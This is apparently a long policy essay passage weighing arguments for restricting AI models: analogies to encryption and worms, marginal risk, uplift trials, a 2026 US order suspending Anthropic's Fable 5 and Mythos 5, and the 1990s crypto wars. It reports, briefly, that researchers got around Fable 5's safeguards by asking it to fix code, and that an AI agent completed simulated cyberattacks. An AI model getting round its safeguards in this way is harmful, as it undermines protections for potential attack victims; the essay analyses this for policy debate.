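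An advocate of regulation might compare AI models to nuclear weapons because both could kill a great many people. A critic then compares open models to encryption software because both circulate as files that anyone can copy. The advocate objects that models and encryption differ in how people build them, what they cost and who uses them. But models and nuclear weapons also differ in all of those ways. The advocate accepts their own comparison because of one resemblance but expects the critic's to match almost perfectly. Opponents of regulation can make the same mistake.

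Standards of proof can reasonably differ, though. Criminal courts demand stronger evidence than civil courts because sending an innocent person to prison is worse than making the wrong person pay damages, and they apply that standard to every defendant. An advocate can likewise ask for better evidence that a virology model is safe than that a word processor is safe. This isn't an isolated demand if the advocate would ask the same of anything else that might do as much harm.

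### Five differences people claim for AI

People who say AI is different tend to mention one of the five features in this table. Most of these features also apply to familiar things that nobody wants to ban.

| Claimed difference | What else fits | A version that someone could test |
|---|---|---|
| AI can act on its own | Thermostats, autopilots, computer worms | The system can carry out a long series of harmful steps without a person approving each one |
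| AI works at scale | Email, printing presses | One person can try to defraud a million people for less than a stated sum |
| Nobody can recall AI | Encryption software, published papers | Nobody can retrieve or disable every copy after release |
| AI is general | Ordinary computers | Training the system for lawful tasks also gives it harmful skills that nobody trained it for |
| AI may exceed human ability | Calculators, chess programs | The system can get around safeguards without its human supervisors noticing |

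Only the claim about recall is clear enough to test as it stands. Open-weight models can't be recalled once released, but closed ones can, so the claim is about a way of releasing AI. Encryption software can't be recalled either, so an advocate who relies on this claim has to add something else, such as the kind of harm the copies could do.

The other four are only labels until the advocate explains them further. "AI can act on its own" is relevant if the worry is that a machine might do harm with no person involved whom the law could deter, but it has little to do with a fraudster who directs the model himself. Once the advocate makes the claim precise, the best comparison is probably a computer worm, which spreads without anyone directing it. Most people accept laws against releasing worms, so this comparison helps the advocate.

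"AI works at scale" is a weaker reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. Email made fraud much easier, and governments prosecuted fraudsters but kept email legal. The advocate needs to explain what the model makes easier, by how much, and why prosecution would no longer be enough. Calling AI "general" is an even weaker reason, because people usually consider it an advantage that ordinary computers are general-purpose.

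The claim that AI may exceed human ability combines a fact with a forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems without safeguards already beat experts on virology benchmarks, and chess programs passed the best human players long ago. Whether a particular system could outwit its supervisors is a separate question, which success at chess doesn't settle.

These features may also matter in combination. A critic who answers "thermostats act on their own, nobody can recall a published paper, and calculators exceed human ability" hasn't found anything that does all three. But anything is unique if the description is long enough, so every condition has to contribute to the harm. One test is to drop a condition and see whether the verdict changes. A system that could act alone, outwit its supervisors and copy itself beyond recall would be much less alarming if someone could switch off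 every copy, so the condition about recall does contribute to the harm.

### Fallacy labels and matters of degree

Some philosophers would rather not talk about fallacies at all. *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci, 2015) presents a dilemma called the Fallacy Fork. If a critic defines a fallacy strictly, hardly anyone outside a textbook commits it, but if the definition is loose enough to cover many people, a lot of them are reasoning perfectly well. For example, textbooks warn against concluding that one event caused another merely because it came first. Few people think the order of events is enough to prove causation, and someone who feels sick a few hours after eating mushrooms is right to suspect the mushrooms.

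In Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy*, Boudry describes how he used to send his critical thinking students to look for fallacies in newspapers and political debates. They started seeing fallacies everywhere, but most didn't hold up under scrutiny. When he tried the exercise himself, he found almost none, and he eventually dropped it.

The same dilemma applies to special pleading. On a strict definition, it means exempting a case for no reason, which hardly any advocate does. On a loose definition, it means exempting a case for a bad reason, and the two sides already disagree about whether the reason is bad. Calling the police chief's distinction special pleading therefore adds very little to an explanation of what is wrong with it.

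The parallel arguments are less exposed to this criticism because they depend on facts about encryption or computer worms and don't need a label. The five checks don't need one either. Boudry and colleagues suggest that someone who suspects a fallacy should ask what else would have to be true for the argument to be reasonable. A critic could ask the police chief, "What rule would allow encryption and still forbid this model?", and the chief might have a good answer. Asking this is also more polite, which matters because Juthe reports research in which audiences judged speakers who used mocking comparisons to be less ethical and less competent.

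Another objection is that similarity is always a matter of degree. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, an encyclopedia article, describes analogical arguments as supporting their conclusions with varying degrees of strength. A model may coach a novice better than a textbook, and a textbook is better than nothing. But differences of degree can be relevant. Driving past a school at a hundred miles an hour differs only in degree from driving past at twenty, but it is much more dangerous. An advocate who relies on a difference of degree should say how much is too much and how large the model's marginal risk is.

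A partial difference weakens a comparison, but the comparison still counts against the premise. If the advocate narrows the premise by adding a plausible difference, people will be less sure that encryption satisfies the narrower premise.

Botting (2017), in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, accepts that further comparison cases seem to add force to an argument. Extra cases also show how well a claimed difference holds up. Suppose the police chief exempts encryption because it protects banks, cash because it is traditional and curtains because they are cheap. Each exemption might sound plausible alone, but together they suggest that he is making up reasons as he goes along. He would be much more convincing if he could exempt all three with one rule.

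The method can show that an advocate has no rule, or has one that is irrelevant or lacks evidence. People may still disagree about how much weight to give a rule that is relevant and supported by evidence, and the checks can't settle that.

### When the advocate has an interest

The company that wants its competitors' open models banned would profit from the ban. A safety organization may raise more money when AI seems more dangerous, and a firm that sells hardware for running open models gains when those models seem harmless. None of this refutes what they say, but Boudry and colleagues think it reasonable to be suspicious of medical researchers paid by drug companies and to examine their work more closely.

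For example, the psychologist Daryl Bem published apparent evidence of psychic powers. Many sceptics distrusted his results before looking at them carefully, because they knew he was sympathetic to the paranormal. Others then failed to replicate the results and found major flaws in his methods. His sympathies were a good reason to look for those flaws, but only the flaws and the failed replications discredited the results.

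An advocate's interest in the outcome matters most when other people have to take the advocate's word for something. Anyone can read the company's proposed rule and check whether it names a favoured case or bears on how fraud happens, so the company's profits are irrelevant to those checks. But if the evidence that open models are more dangerous comes from the company's own unpublished tests, someone with nothing to gain should repeat them.

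## Dual-use arguments and general-purpose tools

For an AI model that finds security holes in software, the barest form of the dual-use argument has three lines.

1. This model can help people who attack computers as well as people who defend them.
2. Governments should restrict whatever can serve harmful as well as good ends.
3. So governments should restrict this model.

The claim about the model is true of any model that is good at programming. The general premise, in the second line, would also justify restricting computers, since every computer attack requires a computer, and chemistry teaching. A pupil who learns why some compounds release a lot of energy has learned a little about explosives, but nearly everyone thinks schools should teach chemistry. Taking "restrict" to mean only "require a licence" doesn't help the argument much, because few people would want pupils to need a licence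 for chemistry lessons.

Security-testing software is a closer comparison, because much of it exists to break into computers. Metasploit is a library of ready-made attacks that companies run against their own networks. Kali Linux is an operating system that includes many similar tools. Fuzzing means feeding a program malformed input until it crashes, which often reveals a security hole. Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in computer security, recalls in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that people feared all three, as they had feared strong encryption in the 1990s. Each time, those who argued that the technology would help defenders won the debate, and Saxe thinks they were right.

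### The 2013 controls on "intrusion software"

Governments once adopted a rule that came close to the bare dual-use argument. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", roughly meaning software that evades a computer's defences to take data from it or make it run someone else's instructions. The members were mainly worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments, but the controls also covered the technology for developing such software. That included the kind of information a researcher often has to send a software maker to prove that a security hole is real.

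Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company, served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the controls. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the 2013 wording accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure (reporting security holes to people who can fix them) and incident response (dealing with an attack that is under way or has already happened). A hospital under attack can't wait for a government to decide whether a foreign specialist may look at the attacker's code.

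The members eventually agreed to exempt defensive work, and since 2017 the controls on technology have not applied to vulnerability disclosure or incident response. These exemptions pass most of the five checks for a relevant difference. They name an activity instead of a favoured company, and there is a reason for them, since reporting a vulnerability helps someone fix it. The drafters needed them because the same code can be used to attack a system or to show that it is vulnerable, and a definition based only on what the code does covers both uses.

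### Weighing harm against benefit

A more careful advocate would say that governments should restrict a technology when it adds more harm than benefit and the restriction would reduce that harm. This premise does not justify restricting computers or chemistry lessons, because they do far more good than harm, but it still supports keeping dangerous pathogens in authorized laboratories. Harm that would have happened without the technology does not count, and restrictions that criminals can easily get around are not justified.

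The argument still needs to compare the harm a restriction would prevent with the benefit it would lose. Suppose a model adds 10 units of harm and 6 units of benefit a year. A restriction would stop only a fifth of the harm, because most criminals would switch to a foreign model, but honest users would lose two-thirds of the benefit. Although the model does more harm than good, restricting it would prevent 2 units of harm and lose 4 units of benefit. A restriction can also be worthwhile when a model does more good than harm. If a model adds 6 units of harm and 10 of benefit, an identity check that stops 80% of the harm and loses 5% of the benefit would prevent 4.8 units of harm and lose 0.5 units of benefit.

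The advocate should therefore compare what the restriction prevents with what it gives up. If it prevents a share *f* of the added harm *H* and loses a share *g* of the added benefit *B*, it is worthwhile only when

*fH* > *gB*.

Even this version covers some things it shouldn't. A newspaper column full of bad medical advice may do more harm than good, and banning it would prevent some of that harm, but most people would object to the ban. The advocate could count the danger of letting governments suppress columns as a major harm of the ban. The advocate could instead exempt speech from the premise, but that would make it harder to justify restricting published research.

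### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues brought the term "marginal risk" into the debate about open models in 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed that anyone who warns of a danger from open models should name the threat, describe how serious it is without those models, and explain how well existing defences deal with it. Only then can that person show how much risk the models add and how hard the added risk would be to defend against. Someone worried about scam emails, for example, would have to start with the scams people already write by hand and the spam filters that catch many of them. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research at the time was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models.

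The small additions that Bengio and colleagues warned about can escape notice because each new model becomes part of the existing technology against which people judge the next one. Suppose each model makes attacks 5% more likely to succeed than the model before it did, and regulators allow any increase below 10%. Every model passes, but after 14 releases attacks are almost twice as likely to succeed as they were before the first (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98).

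Developers already use baselines of this kind. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, relying only on the model assigned to them. The developers wanted to know whether their forthcoming model, Beam, would help novices more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The trial was small and one result was far out of line with the rest, so they concluded only that neither model gave novices material help. But if both models had helped equally and a great deal, this comparison would have put Beam's marginal risk at zero.

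Appeals to marginal risk can also prove too much. A factory owner might argue that his waste adds only 1% to the poison already in a river, but nobody would accept that as a reason to let him dump it. Information is different because another copy of instructions that anyone can already get adds hardly any danger, while another load of waste makes the river worse. The appeal therefore works for a model that only matches what people can already download, but not for a long series of models that each go slightly further.

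Regulators could compare every model with the tools available on a fixed date, which would reveal the doubling in the example. But a fixed baseline is a poor guide to whether to release a particular model, because withholding it protects hardly anyone if an equally capable one is already available. It would make sense to use current alternatives to help decide whether to withhold a model, and the fixed baseline to help decide whether other defences, such as the screening of DNA orders, need to be stronger.

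### Attackers and defenders

Marginal risk also depends on what defenders do with the technology. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year to break into a country's hospitals and 1% of the attempts succeed, at a cost of $10 million each. The expected damage is $10 million a year. A new model then raises the success rate to 1.2%. The hospitals use the model too, and because it helps them to detect break-ins and restore their systems, each success now does 30% less damage. The expected damage is

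100 × 0.012 × $7 million = $8.4 million.

Attackers succeed more often, but the hospitals lose 16% less. The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Case | Attempts | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 100 | 1.0% | $10m | $10.0m |
| With the model | 100 | 1.2% | $7m | $8.4m |
| Attackers gain more skill | 100 | 1.5% | $7m | $10.5m |
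| More people attack | 120 | 1.2% | $7m | $10.1m |
| Defenders gain less | 100 | 1.2% | $9m | $10.8m |

The conclusion reverses if the success rate rises above about 1.43%, the number of attempts reaches 120, or the reduction in damage falls below about 17%. The number of attempts may matter most, because a model that does most of the work could easily lead more than 20 extra people to try.

Saxe's argument for releasing such models uses the same calculation with different numbers. He reports that testers hired by his employers to probe their defences got in alarmingly often, so he thinks attackers already succeed more or less at will. If the success rate is already 90%, AI can multiply it by at most 1.11, and any cut in damage of more than 10% outweighs that. He adds that if a shortage of undiscovered security holes had been holding attackers back, AI would have caused a surge of break-ins,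 and he has seen no sign of one. Defenders, however, have huge backlogs of known problems that they lack the staff to fix, and AI could eventually give them a hundred agents for every human engineer.

This is a good argument about skilled attackers, but it is less reassuring about people who couldn't have attacked anyone before, because they would increase the number of attempts. The lack of a surge so far is also weak evidence about the next year. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months, although it also describes a limited period in which defenders can get ahead. Saxe himself says he would support locking down a model if the evidence favored it.

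The calculation also works better for hospital computers than for pandemics. A country can absorb an average of 1.2 hospital break-ins a year, but one successful release of a dangerous virus might kill millions of people, and cutting the damage by 30% would still leave a catastrophe. Defenders may also benefit more slowly in a pandemic, because a new vaccine takes months, while a company can install a software patch overnight.

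### Whether AI helps novices

Researchers can measure part of this sum with an uplift study, in which they give the same tasks to people with and without AI and compare the results. If the people without AI can still use the internet, the study directly tests whether AI helps more than search engines and online textbooks do.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public laboratory trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly gave 77 people access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

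Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The figures are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The people with AI got further on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

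AI helped much more on tasks that people could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that experts had tried, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

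The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise suggests that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It also cites evidence that newer models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus, which would make the laboratory trial less reassuring, since it tested models from mid-2025. Earlier laboratory trials are weak evidence either way because they were very small. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants and another with ten.

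The evidence on cyberattacks changed even faster. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The trial ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 people, half of whom had AI. On the easiest of three complete simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical backgrounds, but the effects on completion were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. The models' safeguards also got in the way, as half of the people with AI had requests refused.

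RAND published that study on May 28, 2026, and four weeks later published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues. They gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands by itself. With simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants in the earlier study had eight hours. The test of the agent had no control group, and nobody was defending the computers it attacked. Sperisen and colleagues point out that such tests leave out any help AI gives defenders.

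An advocate can therefore argue that, for some tasks, AI differs from search engines and textbooks in a relevant way. AI helps novices answer hard biology questions much better than the internet does, and an agent can carry out a simulated attack that a textbook can only explain. For novices working in a laboratory, the best trial neither establishes a difference nor rules out a large one.

This evidence is not enough to justify a restriction. The studies estimate how much AI changes an attacker's chance of success, but the hospital calculation also requires the number of attempts and the damage from each successful one.

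### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic's Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes, so the company gave it only to trusted organizations. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. Amazon researchers soon reported a way around the safeguards. Anthropic and Moussouris both say it involved asking the model to fix code. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive mentioned the problem to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The export order followed, and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

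Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues, in effect, that the government's argument proves too much. According to Anthropic, the government's premise is roughly that it should withdraw any model if someone finds even a narrow way around its safeguards. Anthropic objects that applying this standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". It suspects that no company can yet build safeguards that nobody can get around, and Herrera and Nolan report that many AI security experts think all current models are vulnerable. The premise would therefore require withdrawing every leading model, which hardly anyone wants.

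An administration official gave a narrower reason in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying that the government did not consider other models to be national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Any model at that level would have to go through the administration, which would check that the government's own defences were ready. On this account, the premise is that the government should withdraw a model if it has Mythos-level hacking ability and people can get around its safeguards, which does not apply to weaker models.

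The narrower premise does fairly well on the five checks. "Mythos-level" refers to a product, but officials could replace it with a measured level of ability. That ability bears directly on the harm, and Anthropic had already treated it as a reason to keep Mythos from the public. The government also seems to have applied similar caution elsewhere, since Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. This matters because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over military uses of its models, which gave people reason to suspect it was singling the company out.

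The narrower premise applies to Fable only if the workaround gave people Mythos-level abilities, which is difficult to establish. Officials said it did, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Separately, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a team at the UK's AI Security Institute had announced "substantial progress" towards a method that would defeat Fable's safeguards much more generally.

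Anthropic disagreed about what Amazon had found. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized an open letter from security experts that made a similar point. He told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, that only the Mythos models could turn such results into fully autonomous attacks. More than 80 people had signed the letter by the time Reuters published *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

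The number of signatures makes the outside evidence look stronger than it was. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, and Anthropic had given it to her. The other experts knew a great deal about what AI models can do but relied on other people's accounts of this incident. The government did not publish evidence that the workaround had unlocked anything special. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's account, although much of it comes from Anthropic.

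Moussouris also argued that the model had done what defenders need, and that removing its ability to fix code would make it worse at defence. In her view, the order repeated the mistake of the 2013 Wassenaar controls. A rule against models that can find and fix security holes would cover every capable coding assistant.

Her objection is in some tension with Anthropic's. If weaker models could do the same work as Fable, attackers gained little from the workaround, but defenders also lost little of that work when Fable went offline. Defenders lost much more when Mythos went offline, because trusted organizations were using its full abilities to find holes in their own software. Amazon's report was a reason to worry about the safeguards on Fable, the public version, but it gave little reason to take Mythos away from organizations that Anthropic had deliberately given a less restricted model.

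Officials had another reason that fits Mythos better. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that they suspected a China-linked group had used it. Reuters reports that the Commerce Secretary's letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. But the order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a defined set of countries and didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. Concern about Chinese spies supports restricting access for people who might pass the model to them, but a further argument is needed to justify cutting off, for example, a hospital in Denmark.

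After two weeks, on June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of US organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, but Sobhan reports that it kept the power to reimpose them. By then Anthropic had added a filter that, according to the company, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests, a drawback of the kind Moussouris had predicted.

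Anthropic still said that it was probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such workarounds. Herrera and Nolan cite mid-June press accounts in which officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic's charge was fair as applied to that demand. The government accepted imperfect safeguards when it lifted the controls.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, then began drafting a way to score the severity of future workarounds. The first criterion, how far a workaround takes the user beyond existing tools, measures marginal risk. The other three are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily people could learn the technique. A score like this would have given both sides something more specific to argue about in June. But its baseline also moves, so a workaround that unlocks the same abilities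 will score lower as ordinary models catch up with Mythos, even if those abilities are just as dangerous.

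## Enforcement arguments in the crypto wars

Critics who compare AI models to encryption usually assume that strong encryption should be legal. Police forces and intelligence agencies have disputed this since the 1990s, in a series of political fights known as the crypto wars. Their enforcement argument was that strong encryption defeats wiretaps that judges have authorized, so governments should limit it or make companies build in a way for the state to read messages. The US government largely gave up that policy in 1999 and 2000, but this doesn't show that the argument was unsound.

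### The officials' argument

In July 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh gave a Senate committee a careful version of the enforcement argument. In *Encryption Statement of Louis J. Freeh* (Freeh, 1997), he said that businesses and ordinary people needed strong encryption, but he asked for key escrow, in which a third party holds copies of encryption keys so that the state can obtain them. In his version, which he called key recovery, a bank or another trusted organization would keep the copies. Users could recover lost keys, and police with legal authority could obtain keys.

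Freeh cited wiretaps used against serious crimes. One had let the FBI stop a plot to bomb the United Nations building and two New York tunnels while the plotters were mixing the explosives. Another had saved a boy from two men who planned to kidnap and kill him. Freeh also stressed that police would need a court's permission. The US Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches but allows reasonable ones, and he thought uncrackable encryption would upset that balance by making even a lawful search useless. He conceded that some criminals would find products without key recovery, but he wanted to keep such products from becoming the standard.

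Officials still make this argument. The Department of Justice's *Lawful Access* describes "warrant-proof" encryption as creating a lawless space for criminals. In *Deputy Attorney General Jeffrey Rosen Delivers Remarks*, Rosen said nobody would accept closed rooms where adults could groom children they didn't know.

Written out, the argument is:

1. Strong encryption stops police from reading messages that a judge has authorized them to read.
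2. Governments should not let a technology defeat searches that judges have authorized.
3. So governments should limit strong encryption or require a way in.

The warrant makes this general premise narrower than a rule against anything that helps criminals hide. Curtains are no longer a counterexample, because police with a warrant can enter and look behind them, but whispering in an empty field and burning a letter still are. In 1996 Shari Steele and Danny Weitzner compared banning a form of cryptography to forbidding people to speak a language that the police don't understand. An official could answer that whispering protects one conversation at a time, while a popular app protects every message automatically. This difference is relevant to how the harm arises, and it narrows the premise to communication systems that companies sell to the public.

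The closest comparison is then the telephone network, where Congress accepted the officials' premise. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required phone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order could tap them. But Congress was unwilling to extend the premise to encryption. Under the Act, a carrier need not decrypt its customers' messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key. Swire and Ahmad (2012) add in *Encryption and Globalization* that the law left out internet communications.

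Freeh asked whether anyone would allow cars that could outrun the police, or houses that firefighters couldn't enter. Many legal sports cars can outrun a police car. Some American fire codes require a key box on large buildings, which is a little like key escrow, but ordinary householders don't have to leave a spare key with the fire department, and firefighters break the door down instead. The equivalent for encryption is breaking into one suspect's phone with a warrant, which is a different policy from the one Freeh wanted.

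### Munitions, PGP and the Clipper chip

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) tells the history of the 1990s crypto wars from the winning side. The US government classed encryption as a munition because, for most of the century, hardly anyone but soldiers, diplomats and spies had used it. Academics had been publishing strong methods since 1976, despite official attempts to discourage them, but exporting an encryption product still required a licence. The government usually refused one if the product's keys were longer than 40 bits.

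A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. Trying every value of a 56-bit key therefore takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long. The limit applied only to exports, but many companies didn't want to make two versions of a product, so Americans often got the weak version too.

In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden added a passage to an anti-terrorism bill saying that communications companies should make sure the government could read messages when the law allowed it. The bill failed, but the passage alarmed Philip Zimmermann, a programmer who was writing Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program. He released it free that year, and copies soon appeared abroad. In 1993 US Customs opened a formal investigation into whether someone had exported PGP illegally. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

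The White House announced its alternative, the Clipper chip, on April 16, 1993. This government-designed microchip for telephones worked in three steps.

1. Each chip had a unique key, and two federal agencies each kept half of a copy.
2. During an encrypted call, the chip also sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This identified the chip and contained the key for that call, in encrypted form.
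3. Police who had tapped the call and had legal authority could get both halves of the chip's key, put them together and use the result to unlock the key for the call.

Companies could choose whether to use the chip, but the government promised to buy many and hoped other buyers would follow. Two of the 320 public comments it received were favourable. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code whose keys the government held.

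In June 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, published a way around the third step. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the access field looked valid, but it checked this with a checksum only 16 bits long. About one random field in 65,536 would pass, so a computer could keep trying until it found one. Users could then have the government's strong encryption without the government being able to listen. Blaze had shown that the access didn't work and that the designers had missed something important, but not that criminals could eavesdrop on honest people's calls.

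The Clipper chip failed, but the Clinton administration kept pursuing key escrow. In 1996 it proposed that private companies hold the keys instead of federal agencies. It offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, and more than fifty eventually joined an alliance to do so. That November Clinton moved non-military encryption off the Munitions List and put the Commerce Department in charge of it. In May 1997 Blaze and other leading cryptographers published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, which concluded that such systems would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use. The OECD, a group of rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow that year, and the European Commission rejected it.

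### Code as speech

Phil Karn was one of three Americans who challenged the export rules in court. He asked to export a disk containing source code (the text programmers write) from a book on cryptography. The government let the book be exported freely but refused a licence for the disk, which held the same code. The disk would have saved a foreign reader some typing, which is a weak basis for a munitions rule. A judge in Washington nevertheless dismissed Karn's case in 1996.

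Daniel Bernstein, who had written a program that turned a type of code the government let people export into an encryption tool, did better in California. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She later held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they made people get permission before speaking. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999, but the full court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case and never issued its own.

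Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to publish encryption programs from his course, lost in the trial court in 1998. In April 2000 an appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code and sent his case back. The appeals ruling helps people who publish code, but it doesn't establish that a company may sell a messaging service without giving the state access. Whether it extends to the weights of an AI model is a separate dispute.

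The government had already relaxed its export rules before the Junger ruling. On September 16, 1999, when 258 House members were sponsoring a bill to loosen the rules, the White House announced that it would drop nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption. The new regulations, issued in January 2000, exempted published source code such as PGP's.

### Why key escrow failed

Scholars disagree about which objection was decisive. Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven participants in the dispute for *A Milestone in Encryption Control* and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign sales was decisive. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, told them that industry was "the biggest factor" and that the court cases were never treated as relevant in briefings for senior officials. Dorothy Denning, an FBI adviser who had championed the Clipper chip,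 also gave industry the largest role.

Richard George of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helped design the Clipper chip, was the only one to disagree about industry's role. He thought the main causes were the court rulings and public anger about privacy. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, doubted that privacy groups could have won without industry. An earlier study by Pednekar-Magal and Shields (2003) argued that the White House gave up because Congress would otherwise have forced it to. Others credit Blaze, but Jarvis and Martin point out that key escrow lasted about three years after his paper. Kehl and colleagues call his finding the death blow to the Clipper chip, which is consistent with this because the chip was only the first version of the key escrow policy.

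Jarvis and Martin are probably right about the politics, but their evidence is limited. They approached 55 people, and only about a fifth agreed to talk. Those who did were speaking more than twenty years after the events and had reputations to protect. The table shows why the disagreement matters.

| Explanation for the failure | Reason to doubt it was decisive | Lesson if it was |
|---|---|---|
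| Escrow made everyone less secure | Officials may have been willing to accept the risk | Any similar access scheme is suspect |
| Strong foreign products were available | Governments might have agreed on common rules | A restriction needs wide international support |
| Industry stood to lose sales | Some insiders thought the forecast was weak | The defeat is little evidence that the policy was wrong |
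| Courts treated code as speech | Their rulings conflicted, and officials hardly discussed them | The US Constitution limits such policies |
| Enforcement was hard | Few people could work out how to use PGP | A ban can fail even if its aim is good |

If lobbying decided the outcome, the outcome doesn't prove that the enforcement argument was mistaken. Baker recalled that nobody looked closely at industry's claim that foreigners would refuse escrowed products. He thought a company could have sold them in Turkey, for example, by keeping Turkish customers' keys there. But foreign customers would have refused the products because the US government could read their messages, so the sales argument also rested on a security argument.

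### Did the police go dark?

Freeh predicted that widespread encryption without key recovery would "devastate our ability to fight crime". By his own figures, encryption had frustrated only 12 of the FBI's court-authorized intercepts in 1996, up from 5 the year before. In February 2000, according to The Register (2000), he told senators that the FBI had been unable to decrypt material in 53 cases the previous year.

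The expected surge in encryption was slow to arrive. According to an article from CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, many computer scientists had expected the new export rules to lead to a large number of new tools for end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message. But PGP, an early encryption program, was too awkward for most people. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder notes that as late as 2010, officials decrypted the messages in every wiretap that encountered encryption. In 2015, officials couldn't decrypt 11 wiretaps, according to figures in Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016).

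That record no longer supports the claim that encryption rarely blocks wiretaps. The 2024 figures below come from U.S. Courts and the 2025 figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

| Year | Wiretaps authorized | Met encryption | Could not decrypt | Share of all authorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
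| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

The 2025 share may be too low, because prosecutors filed no report on 329 of that year's wiretaps. But an investigation can still succeed when a message is unreadable, because the same wiretap may pick up ordinary calls. According to U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), arrests in wiretap investigations rose by 3% in 2025, while convictions fell by 30%.

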